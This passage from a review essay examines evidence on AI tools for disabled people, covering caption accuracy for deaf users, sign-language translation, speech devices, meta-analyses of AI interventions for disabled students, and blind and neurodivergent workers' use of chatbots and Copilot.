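Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen (2025), in *Fit for What Purpose?*, evaluated an automatic captioning system called Lexi using a certification test for human captioners, which requires a score of at least 98%. Lexi's English captions scored 99.03% before deductions for confusing one speaker with another, and 98.56% after them. Human captions in a large study of broadcasts from 2018 to 2022 averaged between 98.9% and 99.4%. Lexi did worst on a podcast with several celebrities, scoring 97.37% even before those deductions. A deaf student might therefore follow a lecture well but struggle in a seminar, where several people speak.

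Captions of very different quality can score 98%. In a 9,000-word lecture, that score allows 180 points of deductions, which could come from 720 trivial errors or 180 misleading ones. Rey (2026), in *The Role of Automatic Speech Recognition Live Captions*, found that automatic captions in two university classes met the 98% threshold but contained more serious errors than earlier studies had found.

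#### What viewers think

In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) at Gallaudet University, a university for deaf and hard-of-hearing students in Washington, showed 216 caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, clips from live American television. Some clips had the captions broadcast on air and others had automatic captions. People had probably produced most of the broadcast captions, but the researchers could not establish how each broadcaster had made them. Viewers rated the captions' quality from 1 to 7.

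| Measure | Broadcast captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 33.8% | 17.2% |
| NER accuracy | 95.28% | 94.34% |
| Clips scoring 98% or more | 11 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Viewers' rating, in time with the speech | 5.09 | 5.20 |
| Viewers' rating, with a realistic delay | 3.66 | 4.81 |

When the captions were in time with the speech, viewers rated broadcast and automatic captions about equally, even though the automatic ones had half the word error rate. Word error rate predicted viewers' ratings fairly well for broadcast captions but only weakly for automatic ones. A low word error rate therefore does not show that a broadcaster is giving deaf viewers better captions.

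Delay made a much bigger difference. Broadcast captions typically arrived 7 to 12 seconds late, while the researchers delayed the automatic ones by about two seconds, a realistic delay for live use. Hard-of-hearing viewers, who often listen as well as read, rated the late broadcast captions two points lower than the same captions when they were in sync with the speech. One viewer preferred "incomplete captions in sync with the spoken words" to better ones that lagged.

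Both kinds of caption scored well below Lexi's 98.56%. But the studies used different software and clips, and the Gallaudet evaluators followed strict American guidelines, so NER scores are hard to compare across studies.

Human captioners keep an advantage in difficult conditions. The system in *CARTGPT* (2024) merges human and automatic captions of noisy speech. The merged captions were 5.6% more accurate than the human ones and 17.3% more accurate than the automatic ones, so the humans had done much better than the recogniser. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), people corrected automatic captions as they appeared and cut the word error rate by a third, to 6.2%. Deaf participants wanted to keep a person in this role. One said "A human being should still stand between AI and us", and another called human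 captioners' mistakes "forgivable".

### Names and technical terms

Good speech recognisers routinely have word error rates below 5% in standard tests on typical speech. A lecturer who talks for an hour at 150 words a minute says 9,000 words, so a 5% error rate means 450 errors, or one every eight seconds. A student can ignore some errors, such as a missing "the", but recognisers also get important words wrong. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found that when a recogniser replaced a noun or verb with another word, the new word kept the original meaning only 7.5% of the time.

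Names are particularly difficult to transcribe because many are rare in the training data. Trinh, He and Whitehill (2025), in *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision*, ran Whisper on an undergraduate animal behaviour course from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The word error rate was 32.3% for names and 7.0% for everything else. In one sentence, Whisper transcribed the names of the zoologist Lorenz and his colleague Seitz as "lawrence" and "zaitz".

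Only about 1% of the words in the course were names, so a 9,000-word lecture would contain about 90. Whisper would get about 29 of them wrong, which would add only a third of a percentage point to the overall word error rate. A recogniser could get every name wrong and still be 95% accurate.

When captions turn "Lorenz" into "lawrence", a hearing student can catch the error because they also heard the lecturer. A deaf student who relies on the captions has only the text, and "lawrence" is a plausible name to search for before the exam. Blind people have the same trouble checking an app's output when it misreads a date.

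Lecturers can help reduce caption errors because they know in advance which terms they will use. *Stan* (2026) describes an assistant for a thermodynamics course, where a list of terms such as "fugacity" substantially improved Whisper's transcripts. Trinh and colleagues extracted names from the lecture slides and had a language model replace similar-sounding errors with those names, which cut the error rate on names to 22.7%. Giving a small language model the full slides, without first picking out the similar names, raised the rate to 43.4%.

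Newer systems may have largely solved the problem for everyday names in good conditions. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation with names such as Maria and found that, in quiet recordings, no system did clearly worse on names than on other words. This result may not hold in lecture halls, which are noisier, or for less common names such as Seitz.

### Chatbots and sign language

Captions give access to spoken English, but many deaf people have a sign language as their first language and written English as their second. Jisc's *Exploring how AI can support deaf and hard of hearing students* (2026) notes that idioms and sentence structure can be a barrier for students who grew up with British Sign Language, and suggests AI tools that rewrite text more plainly. Simplifying a text can remove a distinction that an exam tests, so students still need the original.

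Huffman, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *We do use it, but not how hearing people think*, surveyed 80 deaf and hard-of-hearing people about chatbots and interviewed some of them. Participants used chatbots to communicate more easily with hearing people, such as when writing in English, but complained that the tools did not support American Sign Language (ASL) and showed little understanding of Deaf culture. ASL had no standard sign for generative AI, so some signers called it MESSAGE-AI or TYPE-AI, names that reflect their having to type to use it.

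Software that translates signing into text must interpret video of a person's hands, face and body. Translating text into signing requires generating video or animating a digital figure, known as an avatar. Both are harder than captioning because there are more than 200 sign languages, each with its own grammar, and developers have far less material to train on than they have for speech.

In *Nothing about us without us* (2025), Atwell, Bragg and colleagues write that sign language translation is "currently not viable for real-world use". They surveyed 42 people from five continents, 33 of them deaf or hard of hearing. Most favoured developing the technology, but only one had no concerns about it. The most common worries were that hearing people would make the money, which 81% of deaf respondents chose, and that few deaf people would lead or contribute to the work. Fewer deaf respondents,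 52%, were concerned about how well the systems perform.

So better translation alone would not satisfy the critics. They are thinking of earlier inventions, such as the gloves that hearing researchers designed to translate signing, which many deaf people rejected. Opinions also depended on what services people already had. Some feared that the software would replace interpreters, while others hoped to use it where no interpreter was available. Both could be right, since an avatar might help a hospital that has no interpreter at night but be a poor replacement for the one on duty during the day. The survey was small and reached people mostly online and in writing, so it probably missed many signers who are less comfortable with written language.

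### Speaking through a device

People who cannot speak, or whose speech others cannot understand, often use a device that reads aloud what they type or select. Some press keys, and others use a switch or look at letters on a screen that tracks their eyes. The main difficulty is speed. Condado can type a message for a synthetic voice to read, but he rarely does so in conversation because he types slowly and most people do not wait.

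AI can reduce the number of selections a person has to make. Suppose someone makes one selection every two seconds and wants to say "Could you open the window please". Spelling it out takes 32 selections, counting spaces, or 64 seconds. With word prediction, the device predicts each word from its first letters and the words before it. If it always predicts correctly after two letters, the six words take three selections each, or 36 seconds in total. With whole-sentence suggestions, the user might type only "window" and pick from a list of complete sentences, which takes seven selections, or 14 seconds. These times don't include reading the suggestions, and bad suggestions can make the user slower than having none.

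The quickest method also gives the user the least control over the wording. A person who types "window" may want to say "Who keeps shutting that window?", but a language model is more likely to suggest a polite request. The user can accept the request in 14 seconds or spend a minute spelling out the complaint while the listener loses patience. Someone who accepts such suggestions all day may seem more agreeable and less funny than they are. Condado and Lobo cite research by Valencia and colleagues on how language models can both help and hinder communication for people who use these devices.

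A model that has learned from a user's past messages should make suggestions that sound more like that user, though this requires a record of private conversations. Users can also reserve sentence suggestions for routine requests and write their own words when the wording matters. That works only if the device makes it easy to switch and the listener is willing to wait.

People who use speech devices care about how the voice sounds as well as what it says. Someone with ALS can record their speech before they lose it, and software can use the recordings to build a synthetic voice that resembles their own. Many people would prefer this to a stock voice shared with thousands of other users. But if the device also suggests whole sentences, the family will hear a language model's sentences in a familiar voice and may not know which sentences the person wrote.

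Condado's phone app, AVoz, leaves the choice of words to him. He built it around the recogniser trained on his speech. He presses a button and talks, the recogniser turns his speech into text, and a synthetic voice reads the text aloud, on average 1.85 seconds after he finishes. He uses it to order coffee and to explain research ideas to collaborators who do not understand his speech. Unlike a deaf student reading captions, he can check the output himself, because he knows what he said and can hear the synthetic voice. When the app makes a mistake, he repeats the sentence.

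## Do AI tools help disabled students learn?

With good captions, a deaf student can follow a statistics lecture. That access matters a great deal, but whether the student then learns more is a separate question, and the research on it is much weaker than its headline figures suggest.

Suppose a dyslexic student scores 50% on a statistics quiz after reading a chapter unaided, and 70% on a similar quiz after an app reads a chapter aloud. The app has given the student access to the chapter. By the end of term, the student may also know far more statistics, having got through every chapter instead of half of them. But if they score 50% again after reading a new chapter without the app, their reading has not improved. Whether a researcher concludes that the app helped therefore depends on whether they measured access to the text, knowledge of statistics or unaided reading.

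### An average effect of 1.26

The newest estimate of the benefits, published in November 2026, comes from *Effectiveness of intervention using artificial intelligence for students with disabilities* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It pooled 16 studies, most of them of school-age children. Five studies concerned learning disabilities such as dyslexia, four autism and three intellectual disabilities. The tools included an app that reads text aloud, ChatGPT reading exercises, arithmetic practice and smart glasses that help autistic children recognise facial expressions. The pooled effect was g = 1.263, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.950 to 1.576.

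Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can combine studies that used different tests. For two groups, with n the total number of people:

g = (average with AI − average without AI) / pooled standard deviation × (1 − 3 / (4n − 9))

The last term slightly shrinks the result, which tends to be too large in small samples. If 30 pupils who used a tool average 62 marks, 30 pupils without one average 56, and the standard deviation is 12, g is 0.5 before the correction and 0.49 after.

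An effect size of 1.263 is large by the usual rule of thumb, which sets the threshold at 0.8. Park and colleagues call the interventions effective in their abstract, but they warn in their conclusion that the results do not establish that AI caused the gains. If 1.263 were the true effect of using AI, the average pupil with a tool would outscore about 90% of similar pupils without one, and any school that could afford the software would have a strong reason to buy it.

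### Why before-and-after gains mislead

By Park and colleagues' count, only one of the 16 studies randomly assigned participants to AI or no AI. It tested the smart glasses, which autistic children wore at home, and measured social skills, so the 16 studies include no randomised evidence about schoolwork.

The other 15 studies compared scores before and after, and four of these had no comparison group. Children's scores rise over a term for many reasons unrelated to the software, including that the children get older, their teachers keep teaching them, and they have seen the test before. Another reason is regression to the mean. Suppose a school picks pupils because they did badly on a reading test, averaging 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and scores on the first and second sittings correlate at 0.8. Some of those pupils were having a bad day. With no teaching at all, the group should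 average about 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 standard deviations below the mean the second time, an apparent gain of 0.3.

One of the pooled studies shows why comparison groups matter. Chukwuemeka and Agbarakwe gave dyslexic students in Port Harcourt, Nigeria, the text-to-speech app Speechify, and their scores on a reading test rose by 15.20 points. Without the app, students taught by collaborative learning gained 10.21 points, about two thirds as much, and students taught by discussion gained 8.26. The remaining difference of five to seven points may be a real benefit of the app, but the researchers did not assign students at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

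Park and colleagues rated each study against the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that judges education research. The rating depends on whether participants were randomly assigned to groups, how many dropped out and whether the groups were similar at the start. Of the 16 studies, none met the standards without reservations, six met them with reservations and ten did not meet them.

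The studies' results also differ far more than chance would explain. Based on the figures Park and colleagues report, about 91% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies, including differences in bias. Participants used the software for a total of four minutes in one study and 48 hours in another. Because the studies differ so much, their average result does not describe the effect of any particular product a school could buy.

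#### Six boys and a swimming pool

The breakdown by type of disability and student is weaker still. In their abstract, Park and colleagues report the largest effect for ADHD. That result, 1.92, comes from a single study of six boys aged seven to ten who did computer exercises at school, with no control group. They also report that university students had the largest effect of any student group. Those students had motor disabilities and were learning backstroke in a programme that combined AI swimming simulations with PowerPoint and instructional YouTube videos.

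Some of the numbers cannot be right. Park and colleagues compared studies by who ran the sessions:

| Who ran the sessions | Studies | Pooled effect | Printed 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 9 | 1.58 | 0.03 to 1.25 |
| Teachers | 3 | 1.60 | 0.05 to 1.17 |
| Caregivers | 2 | 0.41 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Not reported | 2 | 0.87 | 0.04 to 0.50 |

A confidence interval should contain its estimate, but none of these four does. This is probably a mistake in preparing the table, and it does not affect the overall figure of 1.263. However, one of the paper's practical conclusions, that AI works better when it supports teachers than when it replaces them, relies on this comparison. That conclusion may well be true, but these figures are poor evidence for it.

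Park and colleagues also argue that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successes and of researchers to shelve failures, is not a problem. They calculate that 26,220 missing studies would be needed to make the pooled result statistically insignificant. But that calculation only addresses whether the average is above zero. A handful of unpublished failures could still pull the average well below 1.26.

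### Other reviews and better trials

Paglialunga and Melogno (2025) reviewed similar studies in *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Based Interventions for Students with Learning Disabilities* and were more suspicious. All 11 studies they found reported positive results, which they call statistically improbable for such a varied set of tools and pupils. They rated none of the studies as having a low risk of bias. Four of the 11 studies are also in Park and colleagues' review, so Paglialunga and Melogno's review does not independently support it.

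Randomised trials exist, but most are not about schoolwork. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development* (Mitsea, Drigas and Skianis, 2026) reviews 24 of them, covering ADHD, autism, dyslexia and several other conditions. ADHD was the most common condition, and attention the most common outcome. Mitsea and colleagues judged the trials too different to pool their results. They also included a trial on pupils with mild intellectual disabilities in Saudi Arabia that Park and colleagues class as non-randomised.

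Results from the 24 trials were favourable overall but mixed. Children with ADHD often improved on measures of attention. Adults with ADHD who used an adaptive training app for 12 weeks did no better on sustained attention, verbal memory or mental flexibility. In another trial, adults with ADHD learned about their condition from either a chatbot or a conventional app, and inattention fell in both groups. Without the app group, the researchers would have credited the chatbot with the whole improvement.

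A few studies come closer to what a teacher would want to know.

#### A reading game in 32 American schools

The best trial tested Dysolve, a program that uses AI to generate short language games for struggling readers. In one game, fish swim across the screen as a voice reads out words, and the child catches the words that contain a given sound. The program uses the child's answers to build the next game. In *Results from a Randomized Trial of the Dysolve Program*, May and Van Horne (2025) randomly assigned 848 pupils in grades 3 to 8 to normal lessons with or without Dysolve. The pupils' reading scores averaged near the 10th percentile for their grade.

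Pupils who got Dysolve scored 0.095 standard deviations higher on ordinary reading tests than pupils who did not, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. This is less than a thirteenth of the average effect Park and colleagues reported. The result narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057), so the true effect could be zero.

Most pupils used Dysolve for under three hours in total, though the recommended minimum was nine. May and Van Horne counted everyone assigned to the program, including those who barely opened it. This is the right way to estimate the program's effect in a school that introduces it, but it understates the effect on pupils who use it diligently. They project a gain of about 0.30 for 27 hours of use. That projection is little more than a guess, because almost nobody in the trial came near 27 hours and pupils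 who persist with a reading program may differ from those who give up. The pupils were also poor readers who did not necessarily have a dyslexia diagnosis.

#### Old methods as the comparison

Other studies compared AI with what teachers and parents already do. Samuelsson (2023), whose results Paglialunga and Melogno summarise, compared ways of teaching eight-year-olds to recall arithmetic facts. Among all 1,006 pupils, practice chosen by an AI system worked best, with an effect of 0.80. Among the 246 who had the most difficulty with arithmetic, plain memorisation worked better than the AI system, with an effect of 1.94 compared with 1.63. A school that looked only at the AI system's large effect on these children would overlook a better and cheaper method.

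In a randomised trial by Dong and colleagues, kindergarten children with ADHD read books either with a parent or with a chatbot that adjusted its pace to the child and gave feedback in an even tone. The chatbot group made more progress in spoken vocabulary and in reading characters, according to a review by Mitsea and colleagues. The finding is encouraging for families in which nobody has the time or patience for daily reading practice. It doesn't show that the advantage would last, and Mitsea and colleagues note that most of the trials they reviewed lack long-term results.

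Gharaibeh and Basulayyim gave 30 Arabic-speaking children with dyslexia reading exercises based on ChatGPT and compared them with 30 who had traditional instruction. The effect size for reading comprehension was very large, at 1.66. But the exercises included instant feedback, phonological practice and rewards, all of which a teacher could provide without AI.

Some AI-based practice probably helps some disabled pupils learn. The size of the benefit is unknown, but in ordinary schools it is likely to be much closer to the Dysolve result than to 1.26.

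### What disabled students use AI for

Nearly all of the software in these studies sets exercises. Disabled university students mostly use AI for something else, as a survey at the University of Sheffield found in February and March 2024. Zhao, Cox and Xuanning (2025), in *The use of generative AI by students with disabilities in higher education*, received answers from 124 disabled students, most often people with ADHD, dyslexia, dyspraxia or autism. Of these, 77% used generative AI. Their five main uses were:

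- summarising reading
- getting past a mental block
- brainstorming ideas
- rewriting phrases in an assignment
- structuring an assignment

These match the difficulties the students described. Of those who named a difficulty their disability caused with writing, 29% mentioned proofreading, 21% reading and 20% making their meaning clear. One student with ADHD called ChatGPT "my one go to for how to structure essays". Another, whose depression and anxiety made long texts hard to take in, used it to summarise the course reading. The students were more likely to agree that AI made them efficient than that it had improved their performance, and fewer still felt that it made them more engaged in learning.

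Fewer than 2% of the 7,188 disabled students registered at Sheffield at the time replied, and people who like AI were probably more willing to fill in a survey about it. A smaller survey at Nottingham Trent University that spring found less enthusiasm. *How is GenAI used by Dyslexic, Neurodivergent and Disabled students* (Fletcher, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 31% of its 54 respondents had never used generative AI for study. Some 59% had used it to explain concepts when preparing assessed work, compared with 36% in a national survey of all students, and 35% had used it to summarise an article. Only 2% had put AI-generated text into an assessment unedited.

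Just 9% of respondents said they had used AI as a virtual coach, mentor or tutor. Fletcher and colleagues point out that the national survey counted anyone who asked AI to explain a concept as having an "AI private tutor", which makes tutoring sound far more common than it is. Their respondents valued speed, simpler explanations and not having to ask a person. One wrote that using AI was like having someone in the room "without the pressures of socialising". Others complained that chatbots were long-winded, which is an obstacle for people who use them because they find reading tiring.

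Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *New HEPI and Kortext Report*, surveyed 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, disabled and non-disabled, and found that 95% used AI and 94% used it for assessed work. The 2024 figures for student AI use are therefore badly out of date, and a disabled student who uses a chatbot today is mostly keeping up with classmates who use AI too. If AI saves every student the same amount of time, a disabled student who needed twice as long without it will still take longer than their classmates.

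Randstad's *Student Support Report 2026* (2026) puts the share of disabled students who use "digital tools" at 79%, based on a survey of 1,126 people receiving support at UK institutions. That category is broader than AI, and Randstad sells student support, so the figure is weak evidence of how these students' use of AI has changed since 2024.

### Does the help stop a skill from developing?

Teachers worry that a student who has software summarise every article will never learn to summarise one. Many disabled students share this worry. When Fletcher and colleagues asked for the main risks of generative AI, the most common answer was "inauthentic learning", as they labelled it, ahead of misinformation and plagiarism. One student described a blurred line between using AI efficiently and "getting AI to do too much". In *How Do Disabled Students Use and View Generative AI Tools*, Zhao, Cox and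 colleagues (2024) found that most respondents at Sheffield were concerned about automating their thinking, although few feared losing their voice as writers.

When people hand a mental task to a tool, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, they get less practice at it. There is some evidence that this harms learning among students in general. In research by Bastani and colleagues, students who practised mathematics with AI got more problems right but did worse on a test of whether they understood the concepts. Paglialunga and Melogno cite this research and argue that the danger is greater for pupils with learning disabilities, who need to strengthen their weak skills. Fletcher and colleagues similarly suggest that the effort AI saves may have been useful "friction".

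It matters whether the software sets the task or does it for the student. An arithmetic program that gives a child more sums is unlikely to reduce the child's practice, but a chatbot that writes a student's summary can leave the student with less practice at summarising. The studies that report large effects are mostly about software that sets exercises, while the students in the surveys mostly describe software that takes over part of the work. So even if the effect size of g = 1.263 were entirely sound, a university could learn almost nothing from it about whether a dyslexic student should have ChatGPT summarise the reading.

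#### What is the course supposed to teach?

The usual reply to the worry about lost practice is that the course may not be teaching the skill the software takes over. If software corrects the spelling in a biology lab report, the student loses some practice at spelling, but the lecturer wants to know whether the student understands cell division. Universities already rely on this reasoning when they recommend assistive software. The University of Oxford's *Use of AI in common Disabled Students Allowance assistive technology (AT) software* (2026) lists a program that uses AI to break down essay questions and generate structured outlines, for students with ADHD, autism or anxiety about starting. It describes another program as no replacement for "subject understanding or critical thinking".

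That reply is very convincing for spelling, but much less so for summarising and structure. Deciding what matters in a long document is a large part of what a history degree teaches, and the order of an essay's points is often the argument itself. If AI produces the outline, the student may be skipping what the lecturer wants to assess. The same help could be harmless in a chemistry course, where the student only needs the gist of some background reading. Lecturers could settle much of the disagreement by saying which abilities each assignment is meant to develop, something many of them have never had to do.

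The answer also depends on the student's age. A dyslexic undergraduate has had more than a decade of spelling lessons, and correcting another essay by hand is unlikely to achieve what those lessons did not, so the time would be better spent on the subject. A school's job is to teach a dyslexic eight-year-old to read, and the child will need that skill for contracts, road signs and job applications long after leaving. It would be a kind of ableism to stop teaching that child to read because an app can do it, since this assumes that a disabled child is not worth the effort.

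Defenders of AI use also point out, reasonably, that the worry assumes the student would otherwise do the work. Someone who stares at a blank page until the deadline passes has practised neither writing nor biology. A chatbot's outline may give such a student more practice by getting them as far as writing the paragraphs. Among undergraduates in general, Stephenson and Armstrong's *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* found that AI frees time for deeper learning for some and risks becoming a crutch for others.

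How students use the tool probably matters more than whether they use it. One Sheffield respondent pastes in a paragraph, asks ChatGPT for a more concise version, notes what it took out and then revises the original by hand. This is close to what a good writing tutor would have the student do, but it requires enough skill to judge the changes. Fletcher and colleagues warn that less confident writers are more likely to accept doubtful corrections from such software, and may come to feel that their work is no longer theirs. A student who asks for a summary because the article is too hard to read can't easily tell whether the summary is wrong, much as a blind user of an image-description app can't easily check the description.

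There is almost no evidence either way on disabled learners specifically. Paglialunga and Melogno found no study that had followed students over an extended period to see whether they kept their gains or lost earlier skills. They recommend testing students 6, 12 and 24 months later, without the AI tool and on unfamiliar tasks. Until someone does this, the claims that AI is eroding disabled students' abilities and that it is transforming their education are equally speculative.

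Schools can support both access to lessons and reading practice without waiting for those results. A dyslexic pupil can have software read the science textbook aloud and still practise reading without it, with a teacher's help, in reading lessons. Schools can't offer this combination if they ban the software everywhere or leave it on all day.

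## Do AI tools help disabled people at work and in daily organisation?

Employers care mostly about whether the work gets done, and much less than schools do about whether the worker practised a skill, so the benefits of AI should be easier to measure at work. Blind programmers, the disabled workers researchers have studied most closely, report large benefits, but the newest attempt to measure disabled programmers' output found almost no change.

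### Counting code on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. Its AI assistant, Copilot, which writes and explains code, became free to all users on 18 December 2024. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (Sesari, Mogos and colleagues, 2026) compared what disabled programmers did on the site before and after that date.

To find disabled users, the researchers searched profiles for words such as "deaf", "ADHD" and "disabled". The search returned 9,753 people, most of them irrelevant. The abbreviation ADD, for attention deficit disorder, mainly picked up users who had never replaced the prompt "Add a bio". After dropping that term and the least active accounts, the researchers read the remaining 269 profiles and kept 199 people who described themselves as disabled.

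The table shows how the typical (median) person in each group changed. A commit is a saved set of changes, and the last column counts lines of code added or removed.

| Term in profile | People | Change in commits | Change in lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 61 | −21 | +3,412 |
| Disabled | 45 | −8 | +3,097 |
| Autism | 22 | −8 | +2,019 |
| ASD (autism spectrum disorder) | 21 | −10 | +463 |
| AuDHD (autism and ADHD) | 15 | +20 | −356 |
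| Blind | 14 | −54 | +5,438.5 |
| Deaf | 13 | −22 | −1,220 |
| No disability stated | 70 | −3.5 | −1,882.5 |

Of these changes, only the rise in lines among people who called themselves "disabled" was statistically significant. Sesari and colleagues compared the groups directly and found no evidence that the changes differed between them (p = 0.24 for commits and 0.17 for lines). But with 13 deaf and 14 blind programmers, the study could have missed anything short of a very large difference.

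The bigger problem is that nobody knows which of these people used Copilot. Some had probably paid for it, or used ChatGPT, long before December 2024, and others may never have used either. Only 17% mentioned an AI tool in the notes attached to their commits, but programmers don't have to mention one. The study therefore measures what happened after a price cut rather than the effect of a disabled person starting to use AI.

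The comparison group is of limited use. Its 70 members appear to be the people whose profiles failed the final check, which removed anyone who used "blind" as a figure of speech but also anyone who wrote "potentially ADHD". Some of them may well be disabled, and the researchers did not match them to the others by experience or type of work. Counting lines also doesn't measure how much effort the work took.

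### What blind programmers say

*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* draws on interviews with 39 blind and low-vision software professionals. One used to search up to 1,000 lines of code character by character for a single mistake, which could take a whole day. ChatGPT found one such mistake, missing parentheses on line 998.

Many valued needing less help from sighted colleagues. One called AI "the colleague that doesn't get annoyed at me". AI also let some people keep their blindness private, which mattered a great deal to a programmer who had repeatedly lost contracts after mentioning it.

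The tools often worked badly with screen readers. Copilot beeped at every suggestion and then interrupted the screen reader to read it out. ChatGPT's replies had no headings, so users had to listen to their own question again before reaching the answer. One company built an in-house chatbot that its blind employee could not use.

Blind programmers turned to AI to avoid repeatedly asking colleagues for help, but often only a sighted colleague could check its answers for errors. The interviewers call this the "verification catch-22". One programmer used AI to read log files, the long records a program keeps of its activity, and worried about looking stupid if it missed something that sighted colleagues would have spotted.

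Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, watched 16 screen-reader users work with Copilot on a programming task for about an hour. Reviewing Copilot's answers took longer than any other activity, nearly 12 of the 44 minutes they spent on programming. Only one participant met all the task's requirements. Sighted professionals who tried the tasks beforehand, also with Copilot, mostly finished in 20 to 40 minutes. However, they were more experienced than many of the participants, who included students and two masseurs.

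The participants then used Copilot in their own work for two weeks and recorded 16 good experiences and 15 bad ones. They still agreed that it made them more efficient. One man who had avoided designing screen layouts because of his sight could now produce usable ones, though he asked a sighted colleague to check them. The study had no group working without Copilot, and four of its five authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

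### Why people can gain a lot while output stays flat

Fixing a missing parenthesis changes one line of code, and GitHub records the same change whether finding the mistake took a minute or a day. Its figures would therefore not show some of the largest benefits for blind programmers.

Disabled workers may also benefit from AI by working fewer hours. Suppose a blind programmer finishes ten pieces of work a week in 40 paid hours plus 10 unpaid hours struggling with inaccessible software. If AI cuts the unpaid hours to two, the programmer still finishes ten pieces but gains eight free hours, and output per hour rises by 19%. Several of the professionals interviewed had spent evenings building their own accessible tools, and one had worked overtime so that colleagues would not think he was neglecting a project.

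Another possibility is that people overestimate how much AI helps. Sesari and colleagues describe research by Stray and others on 703 code repositories at a Norwegian public agency, where programmers felt more productive with Copilot but their recorded activity did not rise significantly. People may remember how quickly the code appeared and forget how long they spent checking it. Michael Cassens, a professor who temporarily lost the use of his dominant arm after surgery, reports in EDUCAUSE Review's *One-Handed and AI-Augmented* (2026) that dictation saved him typing, but that rereading and correcting the text one-handed offset more of the saving than he had expected.

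The accounts are detailed enough that the benefits are probably real. Someone who used to spend a day looking for a missing bracket is unlikely to be wrong about saving that time. But the accounts come from people who chose to talk about AI, and the GitHub figures include people who may not use it. To find out how much of the benefit is saved effort, researchers would have to record working hours and requests for help as well as output.

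Outside programming, the best figures come from the American Foundation for the Blind. *Working with the Machine* (Shock and Silverman, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 1,374 US workers, 57% of them disabled. Disabled and non-disabled people were equally likely to use AI at work (68% overall), mostly for writing and research. Disabled workers were more likely to use it to describe images (32% versus 13%) and to caption speech (25% versus 14%). Overall, 56% said AI made their jobs easier and 44% said it made them harder. The respondents were unusually well educated, so the survey is weak evidence about people who work in places such as warehouses or kitchens.

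### Getting started and saving energy

Neurodivergent people, such as those with ADHD, autism or dyslexia, often use chatbots to help them decide what to do first, start it, and keep going when tired. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts by people who said they were autistic and used ChatGPT. One poster, unable to begin anything, gave ChatGPT their whole list of tasks to put in order. Another typed a plea for help while overwhelmed at a public swimming pool, and the reply helped.

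For *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"* (Glazko, Cha and colleagues, 2025), eight neurodivergent people with computing degrees kept diaries of their AI use for a month. They used it to meet deadlines when they had little mental energy, and to get through dull tasks to save energy for interesting ones. Using it was not always a free choice, and one participant described being tired and slow and needing to know what a paper meant 20 minutes before class.

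Checking the output also takes energy. The same person admitted sometimes skipping the check, at the risk of looking like "a clown" in front of others. Someone with fatigue or brain fog is therefore most likely to need AI on days when they are least able to catch its mistakes.

AI helps most reliably when checking the result is much easier than producing it. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility* (2023), describes "Mia", a composite of two people, who has brain fog from a chronic illness. AI was useful for formatting references, because Mia only had to check a few fields. It was much less useful for summarising research. One summary misrepresented a prize-winning paper's finding as advice to consult other people instead of disabled people, a mistake that only someone who knew the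 paper would notice.

None of these studies measured whether people finished more tasks, but they do show what users worry about. *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (Carik, Ping and colleagues, 2024) found that members of neurodivergent communities on Reddit feared relying on chatbots too much and losing human contact.

### Masking

Many neurodivergent people also use chatbots to rewrite their messages, which is far more controversial. Masking means hiding autistic or other traits to meet other people's expectations, for example by forcing eye contact or rehearsing small talk. It can protect people from prejudice, but Glazko and colleagues cite research linking it to exhaustion, a loss of identity and suicidal thinking. People often feel they have no choice but to mask. "It's really not safe to be authentic", said a participant in *Unveiling Technorelief* (2023).

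One autistic worker quoted by Ma and colleagues wanted to tell a coworker that three requests in a week had produced only vague promises. ChatGPT turned this into a calm note asking the coworker to take the lead on fixing the problem. People who see such help as freeing would say it let the worker get the point across without having to work out the tone. Some also find it a relief to talk to the chatbot, because they can be blunt without causing offence.

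Critics answer that the autistic person is still doing all the adapting. Another user eventually ran every email through ChatGPT, felt that other people were no longer dealing with a person, and called this "the ultimate masking". A diarist in Glazko and colleagues' study found that AI made their writing acceptable by removing signs of their culture, and asked "is this really access?" Two white diarists had a happier experience and felt they were learning to write more clearly.

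The two sides are partly talking about different harms. If masking hurts people because it is tiring, a tool that does the rewriting should help. But if it hurts them because others accept only a version of them that isn't real, more convincing masking could make things worse. Asking users which applies to them may not settle the question, since people find their own masking hard to recognise. In *Chasing Shadows* (2026), one participant noticed it only hours afterwards, and another, who scored his masking from 1 to 5, could not decide whether 1 meant no masking.

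The tool's value also depends on how the manager would react to the blunt version. Using ChatGPT is a matter of taste if the manager would not mind, but it is useful protection against an unfair rule if the worker could lose their job. Critics are right that it also spares the manager from having to reconsider that rule, but it would be unreasonable to expect the worker to risk being sacked to educate the manager. Employers can do that more easily by telling staff that a short, direct message is not rude.

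### One research group's compromise

Using AI to meet one person's access needs can conflict with a colleague's privacy. *Reflections and Recommendations on AI Adoption Practice from a Mixed-Ability Research Group* (Madan, Surabiyil Bindu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the five members of a University of Michigan lab tried to agree on rules for AI use. To protect themselves, they present their views through three composite characters: Jay, a blind professor; Taylor, a neurodivergent student; and Evan, who has no access needs.

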